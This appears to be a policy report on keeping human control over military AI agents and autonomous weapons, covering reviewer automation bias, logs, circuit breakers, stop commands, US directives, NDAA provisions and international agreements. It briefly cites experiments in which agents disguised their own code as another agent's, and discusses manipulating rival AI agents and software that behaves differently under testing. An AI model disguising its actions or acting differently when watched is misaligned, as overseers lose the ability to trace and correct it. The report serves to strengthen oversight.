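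A person's value as a check on an algorithm depends more on judging independently than on being more accurate. Suppose the algorithm is wrong 1.2 per cent of the time, and the weapon fires only if the gunner agrees with it. If the gunner is wrong in a fifth of cases, independently of the algorithm's errors, both make the same error only 0.24 per cent of the time. He also holds back about a fifth of the correct identifications. But if automation bias leads him to accept nine out of ten of the algorithm's errors, the combined error rate is 1.08 per cent, so his approval removes only a tenth of the risk.

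Screen design can help a reviewer judge for herself. She can record her own judgement before the software shows its recommendation, and she can check the original evidence instead of a summary. A bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026 would similarly, for five years, require commanders to verify AI-generated targets against a source other than AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026).

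The headquarters can best test whether reviewers still catch bad requests by planting false ones that the system will never carry out. If one request in fifty were planted, the four reviewers would see about three planted requests an hour. If they approve many of these, the headquarters should reduce their workload or openly automate the decision, because approval that doesn't catch bad requests adds delay and gives false reassurance.

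#### The September 2026 hearing

Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that witnesses at a hearing in Washington on 16 September told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. They argued that people have less time to intervene as AI identifies and recommends more targets. The concern therefore covers software that advises people as well as weapons that select their own targets.

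The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing page, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from two human rights organisations, two policy institutes and a university ethics centre, and none representing the armed forces. One witness spoke for Human Rights Watch, whose *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) had warned that armed forces were rapidly bringing AI into decisions about whom to target and how to weigh the expected harm to civilians. The hearing is good evidence of what critics fear, but it did not establish how much time American officers spend on each target.

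Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in that war, said people would always make the final decision on what to shoot. He also said that AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. Both statements can be true, but to judge how carefully officers checked targets, an outsider would also need to know how many each officer approved in an hour and how many they rejected.

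Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, describe how people can lose control of a system without anyone deciding to give it up. As a system proves fast and consistent, its users question it less. It also ranks and filters what they see, so they gradually come to supervise decisions they used to make. If the same data system then reports the results, commanders may judge that an operation is going well because the system's outputs agree with one another. The essay presents no data, but its argument fits the experiments and is a reason to check results without relying on that system, such as by asking the convoy whether the parts arrived.

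### Whether approval hands speed to the enemy

Jensen, Tadross and Strohmeyer (2025) argue for faster decisions in *Agentic Warfare Is Here. Will America Be the First Mover?* They say an opponent's AI agents would dramatically outperform Western staffs that take 24 to 72 hours to reach a decision, and that a side that falls behind may never catch up. Two of the three work for Scale AI, which sells to the Pentagon, and they disclose this interest. In their account, agents prepare options in seconds and people still choose, with a human on the loop and automated tools that monitor the agents.

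That argument is a much stronger case for faster staff work than for removing approval. A 90-second review adds about 0.05 per cent to a 48-hour decision. If agents cut the preparation to ten minutes, the same review adds only 15 per cent. Approval becomes a serious handicap when there are thousands of decisions, or when the enemy's action takes effect before a person could review the response.

Critics of the race for speed object that fast decisions can still be bad. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* argues that designers should build systems for oversight and intervention as well as speed, and asks whether control is meaningful if a supervisor cannot intervene in real time. Tech Policy Press' *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it* adds that the faster linked systems run, the harder it is for people to notice and correct errors. A partly invented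 intelligence assessment could feed into a target recommendation that someone approves within seconds. Some opponents of automation acknowledge its benefits. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy report, grants that there is a serious case for military autonomy because AI handles information faster than any human team can.

#### When waiting costs more than a mistake

Both sides are right about some actions. Waiting for approval is worthwhile if the errors it prevents would do more harm than the delay. Suppose a review catches every false alarm but takes 90 seconds, which lets a real intrusion reach 20 more computers that each take an hour to repair. Suppose also that isolating a network by mistake wastes five hours of work.

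If half of all alarms are real, the review adds an average of 10 hours of repairs per alarm and saves 2.5, so the agent should act at once. If only one alarm in ten is real, the review adds 2 hours and saves 4.5, so a person should check first. The hours added and saved are equal when one alarm in five is real. For the convoy, a 90-second delay does almost no harm and a wrong road could be fatal, so the officer should check, however urgent the general situation is.

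#### The Army's April 2026 exercise

This reasoning supports an idea raised after the US Army's exercise with technology companies on 27 April 2026, in which an imagined enemy's cyberattacks kept adapting to the Army's defences. Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* reports that Pugh, the Army's cyber adviser, asked whether human involvement should vary with the situation. He suggested that the Army might accept more risk from autonomous agents in wartime than in peacetime. Eubank told his staff at Army Cyber Command to work out what this continuum of acceptable risk would look like.

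Eubank wants agents to do more than help people work faster. Axios quotes him as saying that if agents only augment people, "we're going to be more behind than we believe". He also distinguished between human speed, machine speed and organisational speed, according to the U.S. Army. If an agent finds a weakness in a second but the organisation takes three weeks to process the repair form, removing the human reviewer would hardly help.

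The exercise was a half-day seminar in which 14 technology executives suggested how to handle the crisis and officers asked questions, so it did not test whether more autonomy works. Several of the executives' companies sell the kind of tools under discussion. Breaking Defense reports that the exercise produced no definitive answers. It did lead to a plan to give two cyber defence units new AI tools to test, and pilots of 30 to 90 days should provide better evidence.

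An attacker could also exploit a scale that allows more autonomy as danger rises. According to Axios, participants discussed how to lure and manipulate an opponent's AI agents, and an opponent could do the same to the Army's. It could flood the sensors with harmless traffic that looks dangerous, which could persuade commanders to loosen their controls while lowering the share of alarms that are real. By the calculation above, a person should check first when that share is low. The Army should therefore tie the level of autonomy for each type of action to recent measurements, such as how many alarms proved genuine, rather than to a general sense of danger. It should also decide in peacetime which actions will always need approval.

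### Recording actions and setting warnings

Supervisors need to know what the systems are doing and who is responsible for it. Tech Policy Press reports that when asked about AI-enabled strikes that reportedly killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had been used. A log can prevent this uncertainty only if engineers build it in from the start.

Each entry in the log should record the action, the version of the system that took it, the input it relied on and the original source of that input. It should also record the rule or budget that permitted the action, who approved the action, if anyone did, and how long that person looked at it. All entries in a chain of actions should share one number, so that an investigator can trace the isolated network back to the order for brake parts. The agents must not be able to edit the log, since in Anthropic's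 experiments some agents disguised their own code as another agent's.

Every action also needs someone responsible for it, and someone must always be on duty. Annett and Giordano point out that greater autonomy spreads authority among designers, commanders and operators until it is unclear who is answerable for an outcome. In the brigade, the supply officer could be responsible for the orders, the transport officer for the routes and the cyber unit for the blocks. But someone must also have authority over the whole chain, because each of the three might find that their own agent worked correctly.

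A warning threshold is a level at which the software alerts the owner, before anything stops automatically. Useful measures include the number of actions a minute, the share of actions that people reverse, the age of the data, the length of the review queue and the share of requests that reviewers approve. If the approval rate rises to 100 per cent as the queue grows, reviewers have probably stopped reading the requests.

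Owners soon learn to dismiss warnings if too many are false. Suppose the software checks 50 measures every minute and each check has a one in 1,000 chance of a false alarm. The owners would receive 72 false alarms a day. Random noise will cause far fewer if a measure has to stay above its threshold for three consecutive checks before the software sends a warning. This delays each warning by two minutes, so measures that can change within seconds need an automatic limit instead.

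### Stopping without causing new damage

A circuit breaker can react before a supervisor does, as the five-second trading pause did in 2010. If the network-defence agent isolates a computer every two seconds, a breaker set at three isolations trips after six seconds, well before the twenty seconds the supervisor needs to react. The breaker should halt the smallest part of the system that contains the problem. For example, it can stop the agent from isolating whole bases while still letting it block single computers.

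The designers also have to decide what each system will do when it is told to stop, since switching it off can be the worst choice. The parts agent can stop placing new orders while confirmed deliveries continue. A convoy that halts where it is could become a target, so the trucks should continue on the last route an officer approved, or drive to a guarded stopping place. The network-defence agent can keep its existing blocks and add no new ones, but then an operator must check at once whether any block is cutting off a unit in danger.

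Stopping a defensive system can be dangerous. Suppose malware doubles the number of infected computers every minute. If an operator switches off the network-defence agent because it has blocked one base by mistake, a single infected computer could become 1,024 in ten minutes. A ship that turns off its missile defences after a false alarm has no protection if the next alarm is real. An opponent who knows what trips a circuit breaker may trip it just before an attack.

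For these systems, the stop command should switch to a simpler defence that is already running. On a network, ordinary firewall rules could keep blocking known malicious addresses while the agent is off. If there is no simpler defence, the operator needs both an off switch and a way to restrict the system, such as by limiting the area it covers or the types of target it may engage. Staff should also rehearse deciding when to stop the system, because during an attack the person with the stop button has only seconds to judge whether the system's mistakes are worse than having no system.

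The owner on duty must have the authority to stop an agent without asking a superior, because waiting for permission would add to the twenty seconds. The owner should not be punished for a stop that turns out to be unnecessary. Restarting can require a more senior officer's approval, because restarting too early may repeat the failure. Staff should cancel outdated requests before the restart and then bring the agents back a few at a time, so that the backlog does not overload the servers.

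### Working without the agents

After a stop, people have to do the most important work by hand. If each task takes five minutes, four people can complete 48 an hour, or 4 per cent of the 1,200 requests the agents were raising. The headquarters therefore needs a list, agreed in advance, of which tasks come first and which can wait a day. It also needs recent copies of stock records, maps and contact lists that staff can open when the network is down.

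People lose skills they no longer use. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that operators of automated systems lose their daily practice but must still take over when something unusual goes wrong, which is when the job is hardest. The Patriot crews of 2003, whose training the Army had cut, were in a similar position.

A headquarters can maintain these skills by working without its agents for a few hours every month, on different shifts and sometimes without notice. The first drills should take place while the agents are still on trial and some staff remember the old procedure. Each drill should record how long the staff take to notice that the agents have stopped, how many essential tasks they complete and which tasks nobody can do any more. Being able to stop an agent is of little use unless someone can take over its work, so if nobody on the night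 shift can plan a convoy route, the commander has to train someone or keep the convoy agent off at night.

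## Rules inside armed forces and agreements between states

The binding rules on military autonomy mainly concern weapons and usually treat one system at a time. No rule requires a commander to keep a convoy agent switched off at night when nobody on duty could do its work. Rate limits, order ceilings and joint tests are also mostly voluntary good practice.

### Directive 3000.09

The most detailed American rule is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a version from 2012. It mainly requires weapons to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". The US government said in 2018 that the right level differs between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

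In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official says that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That phrase is not in the directive, which defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It sets conditions for approving such weapons but does not ban them.

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. Among other things, they check that the weapon will finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended, and that it will stop or ask the operator if it can't. They also check that lawyers have reviewed the weapon and that operators can switch its functions off. Testing must be realistic and include an enemy who adapts. A substantial change to the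 algorithms, targets or surroundings requires a new review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review, though they still have to pass the tests. They include weapons that only attack targets an operator has selected, supervised weapons that defend a base or a crewed ship against sudden or massed attacks, and autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, probably including some jammers. The exemptions cover many of the systems that react fastest to what others do. The gun that hit USS Missouri in 1991 would have been exempt, and a Patriot battery guarding a base probably would be too.

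The directive barely covers interactions between systems. Testers must analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", and the service that owns a weapon must watch for changes in the weapon's design or surroundings that call for more tests. An official can reasonably treat a new system nearby as such a change, but the directive doesn't require anyone to test two weapons together. Its list of possible causes of failure includes jamming, decoys and coding errors, but not the behaviour of another friendly system.

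The directive also excludes unarmed vehicles, all autonomous cyber capabilities and anything that is not a weapon system. It therefore does not cover a parts agent, a convoy agent or the agents that staff build on GenAI.mil. It does not cover the Army's planned network-defence and hacking agents either, although a runaway exchange is most plausible in computer networks.

Software that finds targets for people to approve is harder to classify. Under the directive, a weapon system can identify and rank possible targets and still count as semi-autonomous if an operator chooses the target. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the whole chain of software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a single weapon system. Linked programs would then be reviewed together, which would come much closer to covering interactions than the current directive does.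 The change would not help with a supply depot's software, and reviewers would still have to guess how an opponent's systems would respond.

### The overdue rewrite

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September, 90 days later, and to review it every year. There was no public sign of a new version by early December, so officials should work from the 2023 text unless their legal staff tell them otherwise. By law, the secretary of defense must notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of any change.

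A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego warned in a letter that a rapid rewrite of the directive could put American and allied troops at risk (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and whether the Pentagon had assessed attempts by adversaries to cause or exploit incidents with autonomous weapons. A good rewrite would have to answer both questions, and answering either one requires examining more than a single weapon.

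The memorandum itself applies to all AI used for national security, including office and supply agents. It requires systems to be "controllable", which it defines to mean that their operation and outcomes can be monitored and corrected. It also requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no supplier can materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. An official can use that provision to demand notice of a new model version in time to repeat the joint tests. The memorandum's only requirement about connections between systems is that agencies assure interoperability, meaning that the systems can work together. It does not address the harm they might do once connected.

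Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, object that the memorandum names no office responsible for ensuring AI is reliable and controllable. This is slightly too harsh, since the memorandum orders the secretary of defense and intelligence leaders to produce a risk strategy and standard test methods within 120 days. But it does not say who must check a particular system, let alone a connection between systems.

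A Pentagon board created in January 2026 can waive testing and contracting requirements unless they come from an act of Congress. The Pentagon's test manuals therefore offer weaker protection than a law would. The strategy that created the board also calls for adopting new frontier models within 30 days of release. At ten minutes a trial, one test site running day and night could complete 4,320 trials in that time, enough to test only 14 pairs of systems 300 times each.

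### What Congress has added

The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of any waiver under Directive 3000.09. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, the notice must give the reason, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver will last. The requirement informs Congress of exceptions but does not extend the directive's review to interactions between AI systems.

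The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft for fiscal 2027. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), the draft would require human supervision, a way to intervene, fail-safe manual control and records of how a system selected its targets. It would also create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Democratic senators wrote most of this text, and the Republican majority accepted it into a bill that also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The House committee's version left more details to the Pentagon.

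The House Armed Services Committee released the final text of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2027 on 8 December (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes sections on standards for networked, autonomous weapons against small drones and on a framework for making certain small drones interoperable. These sections concern linked systems, but interoperability standards usually help systems connect and do not limit what the systems do once connected. Officials should check that the Senate committee's supervision and reporting rules are in the act as passed before relying on them.

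More rules will achieve little without people to enforce them. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts as of February. The Pentagon's independent test office was watching only 15 of about 110 fast-track weapons programmes that month, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. The Senate draft would give the test office more duties in the same year that the Pentagon proposed cutting the office's budget by two thirds.

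### British and NATO rules

Britain's main rule is Joint Service Publication 936, issued in November 2024. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, summarises the publication's standard as "appropriate human oversight", while the Ministry of Defence's wider policy uses the phrase "meaningful human control". NATO's principles, adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. Members should also be able to detect unintended consequences and switch systems off, but each member decides how to put the principles into practice.

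Unlike the American directive, both sets of rules cover military AI in general, so they apply to supply agents as well as weapons. But none of these phrases specifies whether someone must oversee the whole chain of systems, as the hypothetical brigade needed, or only each system separately.

In allied operations, a British transport agent might send requests to an American supply agent that has a different owner and a different standard of oversight. Before connecting the two agents, the forces should agree in writing who can stop the exchange and which force investigates if it goes wrong.

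### What armed forces could require of themselves

#### A register with named owners

In October 2026 GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reported that the Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI as of February. Two months after that count, GenAI.mil alone had more than 103,000 agents. The figures measure different things, since one "use" may involve many agents, but an investigator cannot learn from a list of uses who owns an agent that is flooding a server.

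*Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) proposes counting AI agents as armed forces count troops. The count would show how many agents are standing by, who has authority over them, which missions they are certified for, and how many further agents and tasks they have created without a person writing the order. Nichols is an Air Force cyber officer giving his own views, and his experience of commanding agents comes from a hobby at home. His argument is still notable because he wants agents to act on their own when they lose contact with headquarters. He argues that the records would let a commander delegate more and still answer for the result.

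Registering 103,000 agents by hand, at ten minutes an entry, would take about 17,000 hours, or a year's work for eight to nine people, and the entries would soon be out of date. The platform could instead fill in most fields automatically. A person would need to complete an entry only for an agent that can change something another system reads, which probably excludes most agents that draft reports for one user.

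#### Approval of connections

American government agencies have long used agreements, signed by the owners of both systems, when they connect two networks. These agreements mainly protect information. An armed force could use them as a model and add a page on how the systems behave, covering the maximum number of requests each may send, what the receiver does when the sender is wrong or silent, who can cut the link, and which changes cancel the approval.

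Approving every link separately would be slow, since even 20 systems have 380 possible one-way links. Officials could instead approve whole classes of links. For example, they could let any transport agent query the route service up to ten times a second, within a limit for its whole unit, but separately review each link that lets an agent block a network. Two links that are harmless on their own can still form a harmful loop, so whoever keeps the map of links should check each new approval against it.

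The new Autonomous Warfare Command might do this job for drones. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. Its early milestones concern guidance, careers, legal authorities and the choice of a commander. The Senate's draft would make a similar command responsible for interoperability, but Nichols notes that this command would not cover autonomous cyber systems. Someone else would then have to be responsible for links between drones and the software that defends their network.

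#### Purchase contracts

A contract can require a supplier to provide complete logs, limits that the buyer can set, a working stop command and notice of model changes. The buyer can obtain these terms more easily before signing than after thousands of staff depend on the product.

A rate limit that an Army officer sets and can raise doesn't restrict any lawful use, so it is separate from the Pentagon's dispute with AI companies over what they may forbid. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models, and Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. An agent that a staff officer builds has no supplier, so its limits have to be in the contract for the platform.

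#### Shared incident reports

Civil aviation shows why near misses are worth reporting. In the autumn of 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood a clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but about six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. In 1976 NASA began running a confidential reporting system for the whole industry, which gives people who report promptly limited protection from penalties.

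The Patriot sites that did not tell each other about false tracks in 2003 were in a similar position to United and TWA. Suppose 20 bases use the same pair of agents, and each has a near miss once every five years on average. Staff at any one base would probably take it for a fluke, but a shared repository would receive four reports a year, enough for someone to notice a pattern.

Incident reports could help an enemy who obtained them, so the widely shared version should explain how the incident happened but leave out thresholds and locations. Staff should also report incidents in which every system worked as designed, because those are the cases that matter here. A form with a field for the failed component would discourage staff from reporting them.

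The senators behind the fiscal 2027 draft support new rules, as does the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. The White House argues that earlier administrations' bureaucracy slowed the adoption of AI. Kane and Chaudhry criticize the White House's approach but agree that many of the barriers were long overdue for removal. Avoiding delay is a good reason to exempt agents that only draft text, but a poor reason to exempt an agent that can cut off a headquarters.

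### What states have agreed

No agreement between states deals specifically with how one side's automated systems affect the other's. The existing texts mostly cover how each state should manage its own AI.

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. They pledge to review whether weapons are lawful, put senior officials in charge of high-consequence uses, train personnel, test systems throughout their lives and be able to switch off those that behave in unintended ways. The declaration covers military AI beyond weapons, but it isn't binding, and neither China nor Russia has endorsed it. An early version called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final version dropped that call.

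The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have lost support from the largest military powers. In 2023 both the United States and China endorsed the call to action at the summit in The Hague. Of the two, only the United States endorsed the Seoul text in 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed, according to Reuters. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China did not. The signatories affirmed human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons and supported clear chains of command, risk assessments and testing. Even if every signatory complied, the text would not cover an encounter between American and Chinese systems.

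The UN General Assembly, which has the widest membership, adopted a resolution on military AI in December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. The resolution mentions the risks of miscalculation and escalation, and asks states for their views on military uses other than lethal autonomous weapons. These uses include supply, intelligence and decision support, which most other UN discussions leave out. A second resolution a year later arranged informal talks in Geneva for 2026. Neither resolution binds states.

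States discuss autonomous weapons in a separate forum, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which makes decisions by consensus. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, its members agreed to start developing rules. Experts have two years to draft a text, and states have not decided whether it will be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

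China's position is harder to classify. It has supported banning weapons it calls unacceptable, but its earlier papers defined them narrowly. One condition was that nobody can stop the weapon once it starts, so a weapon with a working stop button would fall outside the ban. In a joint statement in September 2025, 42 states called for "meaningful human control", but Australia did not join them.

How well the new text can address interactions between systems will depend on its definition of an autonomous weapon. A 2025 draft described one as an integrated combination of one or more weapons and other technical components. That wording could cover a sensor, a targeting program and a gun from three suppliers if they work as one weapon. It would not cover two weapons that only react to each other, as the ships did in 1991. Any rules for weapons would also leave out the agents that order a depot's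 supplies.

### Agreements aimed at encounters

The most promising model for rules on how military AI systems interact is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972 after years of dangerous manoeuvres between their navies. Ships had to keep clear of each other and use agreed signals. Crews could not simulate attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. Each side gave several days' notice of actions that would endanger ships or aircraft on the high seas. Naval attachés exchanged information about collisions, and officers met every year to review what had happened.

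The agreement did not limit the size of either fleet, and it needed no inspectors because each crew could see whether the other ship kept its distance. But it did not settle the two governments' disagreement about the right to sail through coastal waters, and in February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea over that dispute.

In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Horowitz and Scharre proposed an agreement on autonomous incidents based on this model. They also suggested marking autonomous systems and keeping them out of certain areas. The table compares the main measures such an agreement could contain.

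| Measure | What it could prevent | What the other side can check |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of autonomous operations | A battery takes an exercise with many drones for an attack | Whether the drones fly where and when the notice said |
| Agreed signals | A crew guesses wrongly whether a boat has people aboard | The signal, if a digital signature protects it from imitation |
| Rules of conduct | An uncrewed boat passes so close that it triggers a defensive gun | Distance, speed and radar emissions |
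| A hotline | Leaders take an automatic burst of fire for a decision to attack | Whether an informed officer answers |
| A ban on automatic retaliation | Two systems keep answering each other | Almost nothing before a crisis |

Uncrewed craft need rules of their own, partly because crews may take risks with them that they would not take with crewed craft. China seized an American underwater drone in 2016 and returned it five days later. In March 2023 a Russian fighter collided with an American surveillance drone over the Black Sea, and the drone was lost. An agreement should state that an attack on an uncrewed craft is still an attack on its owner's property, and that the owner is responsible for what the craft does.

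Minimum distances between uncrewed vehicles should allow for human reaction time. Two uncrewed boats one nautical mile apart, each heading toward the other at 30 knots, would meet in a minute. An operator who needs 20 seconds to notice a problem and another 30 to regain control over a poor radio link has ten seconds left to turn the boat. A minimum distance of two nautical miles would leave 70 seconds. In a narrow strait, the boats might have to slow down instead.

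Signals can cause problems by creating a new link between the two sides' systems. For example, a boat might broadcast that it is uncrewed, and the other side's boat might automatically change course in response. The two navies should therefore test the exchange together, using stripped-down boats that contain none of their secret software. A neutral test site could host these tests.

Hotlines are too slow to interrupt an automatic exchange. The American and Russian defence ministers spoke the day after the 2023 drone collision, and two systems exchanging one reply a second could send 86,400 in a day. A call can help if automatic limits have already stopped the exchange and leaders are deciding what it meant. The other side also has to accept the call, and China's defence minister declined an American one in February 2023, after the United States had shot down a Chinese balloon.

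Agreements like those between navies, which meet in the open, are a poor fit for cyber operations because states hide their intrusions and often route them through other countries. UN members have accepted a voluntary norm against damaging each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime. They could add a commitment not to let software retaliate automatically, but a victim would often struggle to prove who had broken it.

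### Checking limits that exist only in software

A limit on automatic fire is harder to verify than a limit on missile launchers, which inspectors can count. A firing limit may be one line in a file that its owner can change in seconds, and the copy that inspectors read may not be the copy on the ship. Inspections also reveal the thresholds that an opponent could exploit.

Cryptography offers a partial solution. A hash function turns a file into a short fingerprint, and changing even one character of the file produces a different fingerprint. Before a patrol, a navy could deposit the fingerprint of its boats' rules with a neutral body. After a collision, it would disclose the rules to investigators, who would compute the fingerprint again. A match would prove that the navy had not changed the file since depositing the fingerprint, but not that the boat was running it. Secure hardware on the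 boat could record what was running, but the other side would then have to trust the hardware.

Watching behaviour is simpler and works well for routine rules. If a rival's boats came closer than agreed in 2 per cent of encounters, a navy that observed 100 independent encounters would have an 87 per cent chance of seeing at least one breach. But watching in peacetime does not reveal wartime settings. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software detected the test and changed how the engine ran. A weapon could just as easily have a separate mode for war.

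States can make useful agreements about distances, signals and notice without trusting each other's code. A ban on automatic retaliation is much harder to verify, but a state can benefit from adopting one without a treaty, because its own restraint is enough to stop the cycle of automatic retaliation.
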